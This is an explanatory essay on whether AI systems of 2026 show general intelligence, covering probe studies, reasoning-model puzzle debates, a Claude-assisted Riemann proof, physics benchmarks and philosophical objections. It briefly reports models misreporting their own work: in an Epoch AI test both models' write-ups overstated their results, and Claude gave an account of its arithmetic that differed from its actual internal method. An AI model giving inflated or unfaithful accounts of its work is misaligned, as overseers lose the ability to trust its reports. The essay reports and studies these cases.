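They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained model got about 26% wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so the researchers altered the model's activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered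 board.

These first probes had to be fairly complicated because simpler linear ones got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes could read the same model if they sorted discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such models would use the board to learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on 100 labelled examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that end in the same position. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test and 0.62 on a companion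 test of whether it treated different boards differently. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game gave no advantage.

The models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. They were trained only to predict legal moves, and telling such boards apart would have helped little with that.

Vafa and colleagues also found more favourable evidence when they trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. Earlier Othello training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%, so the model had learned something about the board that it could use for a new task. Together, the experiments suggest that the Othello model represents the board well enough to choose legal moves, but that this representation is only partly a general description of the game.

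### A fitted function that fits functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer to perform regression on worked examples in its input. Each example consisted of 20 numbers and a result, calculated by multiplying each number by a hidden weight and adding the products. The model then had to predict the result for a new set of 20 numbers. Every input used different hidden weights, so the model had to work them out from the examples.

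Least squares can find 20 unknown weights exactly from 20 examples. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. It could not have done this by recalling weights from its training, because even the closest match among the 32 million sets of weights used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

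None of the transformer's own parameters changed while it did this. Chollet classed a frozen network as a mere "skill program", but Garg's network learns a new, though very narrow, skill from each set of examples.

The learned procedure also worked on some inputs unlike those in training. When the examples and the question came from different regions of the input space, the error after 40 examples was only 0.004, but tripling the size of the input numbers raised it to 0.58. True least squares would have remained exact, so the network had learned an approximation that was reliable over a wide but limited range. Larger networks were usually more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

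The same approach worked for more complicated functions. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number), a transformer predicted new cases with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning such trees. The comparison favoured the transformer because it had been trained on trees of exactly this type, but the result shows that training can find a learning method better suited to a task than a standard one. Garg and colleagues left open how far language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar.

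### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses cannot solve. Vafa and colleagues drew on this history to test whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them.

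Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger version of this test, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was possible to pass the test.

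Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The models were not told that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models had been trained on text that explains Newton's law many times over, so they apparently failed to connect the numbers to a law they could have stated. The test covered only five solar systems.

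*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the network had no information on which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it never fully learned this. Without a good map of space, it could not calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

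Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary continuous coordinates, adding random noise to make the models more stable. They used probes to look for Kepler's and Newton's quantities inside the models, and scored each probe on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Positions available to the model | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| The last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

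A model that could use a long stretch of orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. A model that could use only the last two positions, which is all Newton's equations need, calculated the force. The ellipse model predicted far ahead more accurately because noise affected it less. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's.

This reply only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. In the new simulations the sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which made the force easier to learn. The researchers also knew which law they wanted the model to learn and restricted the model accordingly. A scientist investigating something unknown would not know which restriction to choose.

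### Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a widely reported paper from Apple, tested them on four puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

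The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to zero with more. Near the point of collapse they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

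Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, showed that Apple had made a serious mistake by including puzzles with no solution and counting every answer to them as a failure. The mistake was in one of the other puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under strict rules about who may be left with whom. It can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

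Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens, or stopping early because they expected to run out. Some had written that they would not list every move of a long solution. This may explain failures on the largest towers but not on those with eight disks, because a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about 12 disks by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255.

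His other main objection was that listing moves is a poor test of reasoning. When he asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all their programs were correct. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had probably seen this well-known solution in training, so writing the program would not show that they could reason. They are right that the programs do not show the models discovered the method. But a model that can write a correct program has a general procedure available, even if it cannot follow the procedure reliably step by step, and most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves too.

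Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

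On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth indefinitely. Output limits therefore do not fully explain the failures.

### How small errors become a collapse

A model's accuracy can fall suddenly even if the model is still reasoning. If each move independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle right is about 36%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real models do not follow this formula, because their errors are not independent. They proposed that small inaccuracies in how a transformer weights earlier tokens add up until they produce a wrong token.

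Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task, c, and two numbers that depend on the model and the prompt. One of these, r, represents the amount of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, a value chosen here only for illustration, accuracy falls like this:

| Length of task, c | Accuracy |
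|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

This looks like a collapse on a graph, even though the noise stays the same throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, was somewhat off in others and failed completely in one case. The fit shows that the Apple results have a plausible explanation other than a breakdown of reasoning, but it does not prove that errors build up in the way Raju and Netrapalli suggest, since they measured only the models' answers. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, so noise may not be the only problem.

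If small mistakes cause models to fail at long tasks, splitting up the work and correcting errors should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The result shows that the length of a task does not set a fixed limit on what systems built from these models can do, though this may not hold for a single model answering in one go.

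### Inside large language models

Large language models are much harder to examine than an Othello model, because nobody has a list of the procedures they ought to contain. Some findings resemble those from the small experiments. Liu and colleagues cite work that found a rough map of the world in a language model's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues cite experiments in which models inferred a fact from hints scattered through their training data and then used it in other tasks. But they also cite evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that each cover some cases.

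In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state and then the capital, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

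The same researchers looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. The model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, when asked how it got the answer. A model that answers correctly can therefore still give a wrong account of its reasoning. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

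### When does training produce a general procedure?

A model is more likely to learn a general procedure from varied data, because memorising becomes less useful. In the regression experiment, Garg and colleagues had only partial success training on 1,000 different sets of weights, but reached almost full accuracy with 10,000. An Othello model trained on about 110,000 championship games chose illegal moves 5% of the time, far more often than the one trained on 20 million random games. Pressure towards simpler solutions can also help, as weight decay did in modular addition.

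Whether a model learns the procedure that researchers have in mind also depends on whether the training goal requires it. A model can predict legal Othello moves without a complete picture of the board, and it can predict orbits without learning the law of gravity. In both cases the models learned what the training goal rewarded. This supports the sceptics' warning that accurate prediction can hide a lack of deeper knowledge. But the orbit models show that changing the design can lead the same kind of network to a different solution.

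Even a model with the right procedure may be unable to carry it out over many steps. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle depends on how local the effects of each move are, how many moves are possible and how quickly solutions lengthen as the puzzle gets larger. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), small models with an external memory extended what they had learned about logic problems to cases with 1,000 parts. They did much less well on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

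Large language models learn from very varied text and then train on many other tasks, so we should expect them to learn a mixture of general procedures and shortcuts. The evidence from inside them fits this. The mixture probably varies by subject. A model could have an exact method for one kind of problem but only rough rules for another that looks just as easy to a person.

Apple's worst River Crossing results came from puzzles that had no solution, and a better design partly fixed the orbit model's failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the same trouble with eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so those retests cannot show whether today's models would still fail when working alone.

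## Do the AI systems of 2026 behave with general intelligence?

The best AI systems of late 2026 can do a wider range of intellectual work than any one person, and in some fields they match leading experts. They have general intelligence, or come very close, under definitions based on breadth and skill. But they keep little of what they learn from one job to the next, often misjudge how much they know, and did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training method. They therefore do less well under definitions that emphasise learning or the process behind the behaviour.

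### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and that the hypothesis limits how far the estimate can be from the true count. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that count can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263. A computer can check single cases like this, but for 167 years nobody could prove that the limit always holds.

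On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

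The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Text that only resembled a proof would have failed, because the checkers reject any invalid step.

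Claude's share of the credit is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it improved a long-standing result on a related problem. The successful attempt took months of work with an expert. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search towards combining two ideas that had already worked in a simpler setting. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

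Alpöge gives one example of what amazed him. The proof is based on an older argument about a similar problem, but that argument relied on something that ordinary whole numbers seem to lack. He and Claude were trying to imitate the missing part with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over the numbers up to a trillion would need a chain of a million lifts.

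The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with expert guidance, but not that Claude would have found the right direction alone. Other mathematical results needed much less help. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

A computer can check a proof, so success in mathematics is also weaker evidence that an AI system can do work where nobody can say for certain whether an answer is right.

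### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 50 problems in theoretical physics, on subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. The team asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply from their own areas, each with a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

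Five AI agents, each a language model with tools for running programs, worked through the whole set of problems without hints, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without it, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

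Astra's answers cost $2.33 each on average with web search. The researchers at first thought Astra had made several more mistakes, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in all of those cases. Each agent had only one attempt under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little.

One problem required adapting a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, a change that had taken one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that critics who describe machine learning as curve fitting would predict. Astra and Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas correctly. On another problem, though, Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a published paper even though the question specified different ones.

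In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation more directly by changing the theoretical conditions of known results and asking what followed. Without tools, five models scored between 19% and 74% on 43 such problems. They scored between 49% and 68% on problems that only required them to derive published results. At least one model therefore coped well with altered conditions, while another apparently depended much more on familiar ones.

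A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models correctly answered over 95% of 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models' written reasoning sometimes did not support their correct answers. Low scores can also mislead. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade physics tests and found that some of the evaluations were broken and models had nearly saturated the leading ones.

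Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result. Physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and to find an easier but still interesting question when the original is too hard. In the team's experience, current agents are bad at making this switch, and when they propose problems they dwell on details that people find dull. These weaknesses, which the team had not measured, could help explain why agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics.

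### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two tests from October 2026 examined other parts of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its work with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it was better than the experts at deciding which experiments to run.

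In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method still did not fully solve the task.

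The studies used different models, but they also set different kinds of task. A researcher can choose good experiments by comparing the options within a problem that is already defined, while inventing a method may require an idea that is not among the obvious options. The Epoch result covers a single task, so it can't show that models are bad at invention in general, and Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof suggests that they sometimes do it very well. The Epoch result does show that models can be excellent in one area and weak in a seemingly related one.

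### Puzzles, memory and physical work

For five years, AI systems did poorly on Chollet's original ARC puzzles, which test learning rather than stored knowledge. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them, using an enormous amount of computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 85% on it in early 2026, according to a personal web page by Meulendijks. These scores contradict the prediction that language models would never solve puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. They are weaker evidence of efficient learning, because developers can train models on many similar puzzles.

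ARC-AGI-3 uses small games instead of fixed grids. The player gets no instructions, has to discover the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with a person. When the test came out in March 2026, people could complete all the games, and the leading models scored below 1%. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what the systems of December can do, but it showed a large gap between people and models that the older puzzles had not shown.

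In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models out of 10 on each ability in their definition of AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
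| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors would surely score higher on reasoning and vision. The score of zero for storing memories is harder to raise because of how models are built and released. Developers normally stop training a model before releasing it, and its weights then stay the same however many people use it. A person who spends months on a hard problem ends up knowing more mathematics, but a language model keeps what it has worked out only if the text remains in its prompt, the model or someone else saves notes for later, or its developer trains a new version on the results.

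Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and external stores as ways of covering up the missing ability. Notes can be very effective, and people also rely on notebooks and libraries, but a new employee who gradually gets better at judging what a particular customer wants may never be able to write that knowledge down.

Alpöge's proof, the physics problems and the research tasks all involved text, code and numbers, so they are no evidence that the same systems could do physical work such as repairing a boiler or looking after a toddler. Whether this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leave physical skills out of theirs.

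### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026, before most of these results, that artificial general intelligence already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023, when the leading models were far weaker, that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

The argument in *Nature* is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads to confirm that they understand something, so we conclude that they are intelligent because that best explains how they talk and solve problems. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines by the same standard, without demanding a single decisive test that we don't have for people.

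They sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes:

- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

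In February they judged that the best models had reached the expert level. They did not require the superhuman level for general intelligence, since hardly any people reach it. The Riemann proof now gives some reason to think that models can also contribute at the superhuman level, at least in mathematics and with expert guidance.

Much of the article answers objections. The replies in the table come from the passages in Daily Nous and from Johnson.

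| Objection | Reply | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The models only recombine their training data. | Then they should fail on truly new problems, and they often succeed. | Well, given the unpublished physics problems |
| They have no model of the world. | Having one only means being able to work out what would happen if things were different. | Partly. Models answer many such questions, but the orbit experiments showed that good predictions don't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law. |
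| They have no body. | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. | Well for intellectual work, though Hawking had grown up moving around in the world |
| They have no goals of their own. | An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never acted unprompted. | It depends on whether the definition of intelligence includes setting goals. |
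| They make things up. | People have false memories and state them confidently. | Partly. A human expert usually has a better idea of where their knowledge runs out. |
| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took one year. | Well if intelligence means skill, badly if it means efficient learning, as it does for Chollet |

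Some philosophers complained that the article's definition shifts from its starting point, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that the alien on the radio might be intelligent without meeting that definition, because some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which many people take to mean something more specific. The complaint is fair, but it affects whether to call a system AGI more than it affects the evidence about its abilities, since a system can have very general abilities and still fall short of a strict definition of AGI.

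### "Statistical approximation"

The most detailed reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a short response in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse ever better statistical approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself.

They argue in part that benchmarks are a poor guide, because developers can train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, and a model may then do badly on real tasks that differ only slightly. They mention research on medical AI in which models still gave correct answers when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were not using that information. This argument is a good reason to distrust public exams, but it applies much less to problems whose answers nobody had published, and hardly at all to the Riemann hypothesis,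 because no developer could have put its proof in the training data.

By 2026, AI had solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Terence Tao's view that these solutions mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. Some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

That was a reasonable assessment at the time, but later results have made it outdated. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it had not stayed open for lack of attention. According to Torres, one number theorist told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and if combining known techniques can settle the most famous problem in the subject, "recombination" no longer describes a limit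 on what the models can achieve.

Another AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is easier to judge because human experts have worked through it. A mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called the implications "staggering".

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think such small effects are hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, and firms' returns depend on how quickly they reorganise their work as well as on what the technology can do. A firm could also get little benefit from a brilliant employee who lacked access to the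 right files.

Their best argument concerns judgement. In an experiment on rating the reliability of news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people, but for different reasons. When evidence was thin or conflicting, the human evaluators often lowered their confidence or refused to decide, while the models tended to answer confidently. Overconfidence has persisted in newer systems. Epoch AI's models exaggerated their results. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters, who expected a proof in about 2035, were also badly wrong, but they were less certain.

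Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Models now depend on people less than they did. Chandra's agents, for example, worked for up to eight hours on most problems without hints. But Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof shows that models still depend on people to some extent.

### How the systems came about

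In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we can explain that behaviour only by intelligence. But engineers designed language models to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. To establish AGI, we would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully account for.

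The known mechanism explains very little on its own. Every model in the physics test was trained in the same general way, yet one solved 49 problems and another solved 21. To explain the difference, we need to know what each network learned to do, and researchers have worked that out only for small models and parts of large ones. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

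Even a complete explanation would not rule out intelligence. Engineers can explain everything a pocket calculator does by its circuits, but it is still adding. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour entirely by the activity of neurons, Vannacci's standard would imply that intelligence had never been needed to explain that behaviour, which few people would accept.

A better version of the objection concerns imitation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments at Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how a system came to exist. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they would need to look harder if they knew the shop was full of convincing fakes. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers build language models to produce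 text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating that appearance as evidence of thought is circular.

This is a convincing objection to the Turing test and to any impression that a chatbot is wise or kind. It is weaker for tasks where success doesn't depend on how human the answer looks. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where the code either runs or doesn't. Lean likewise checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether it resembles a mathematician's work, and most mathematicians would not have written a proof 17 million lines long.

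### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that current systems have "jagged intelligence". People who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at similar ones, but AI may do brilliantly on one problem and fail on a similar one. Her June 2026 article in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives an example from research at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Models did substantially worse on questions with this sort of distraction than on the same questions without it.

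Mitchell adds that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had placed next to malignant lesions more often than harmless ones. The network would be dangerous in a clinic that used rulers for every patient. She also warns that people who design exams for humans assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

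Today's best models can answer the kiwi question, but their abilities are still uneven. Astra solved 49 research problems in physics, but without web search it wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% of the gain that a human method achieved, in the same autumn that a related model was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Unevenness matters most because it makes language models hard to trust. A hospital can assume that a doctor who passes hard exams also knows the simpler things. Nobody can safely assume this of a language model, so users have to test the model on the work they want it to do. Mitchell makes a similar point about jobs, which require people to connect tasks and adapt to surprises as well as do each task well.

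But an uneven system can still be general. Human abilities are uneven too, as Chollet's example of packing shapes in four dimensions shows, and they would look much more uneven to a being that found multiplication easy. Unevenness would be decisive evidence against general intelligence only if a system had so many weak areas that it was really a large collection of narrow skills. The breadth of the physics results makes that hard to believe of the best models, though the low score on ARC-AGI-3 in March was some evidence that they are such collections.

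### What intelligence is

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, rejects judging intelligence by performance. In his account, an intelligent being grasps concepts, combines them into judgements and reasons from one judgement to another, while a computer manipulates symbols that have meaning only for the people who use it. He argues that a computer's output can be as good as a person's and still be only a simulation of intelligence, just as a conjuring trick can look exactly like magic.

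Feser's claim is about process, so no result from 2026 could refute it, though research on the insides of models has some bearing on it. When researchers replaced Claude's internal activity for Texas with its activity for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so something in the network functioned as a concept of Texas would. Feser could reply that the activity represents Texas only to the researchers. To decide between these views, we would need a theory of what gives thoughts, including human ones, their meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on such a theory.

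The Riemann proof has led to a similar dispute about mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of code with no explanation do not yet qualify. This is a serious point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of ability, because finding a valid argument that settled the question was difficult whether or not people can follow it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to greatly simplify the argument.

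### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. It had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The question was about one route to AGI, so someone could doubt that bigger versions of 2025's models would be enough and still expect machine learning to succeed with new training methods or better memory. The survey did not cover whether existing systems were already intelligent, or whether machine learning was only regression. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

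The answers are now 21 months old, and when the respondents gave them, no AI had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or solved a Millennium Prize problem. The respondents may still be right about scaling, because developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger. But the survey records what researchers expected before the most important results, so it is weak evidence of what they would conclude today.

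### The definitions applied

| Definition of intelligence | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Turing: pass for a person in typed conversation | Yes, in ordinary conversation. In a 2025 test described by Johnson, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. |
| Chen and colleagues: broad ability and strong performance, without perfection or a human-like design | Yes. The evidence is stronger than when they wrote. |
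| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | To a high degree, at least on a computer. The measure has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate it exactly. |
| Chollet: acquire new skills efficiently | Partly. Models can learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only after vast amounts of training, and they usually need retraining to learn anything permanently. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Probably not, mainly because of long-term memory. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and newer models would score higher. |
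| Feser and others: have the right inner process | Behaviour can't settle this. |

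## How far does the comparison between expert systems and today's AI hold?

The comparison holds best for how people behave during a boom. Researchers rushed into both technologies, both relied on specialised hardware, and investment ran ahead of proven returns. The technologies themselves are much less alike, because language models learn from data and improve with more computing power, while expert systems did neither. The fate of expert systems is better evidence about whether investors are overspending than about whether machine learning can reach general intelligence.

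### Two booms

Senator measured researchers' enthusiasm by counting paper titles at the main American AI conference and at its sister conference on applications. He compared these counts with estimates of investment.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
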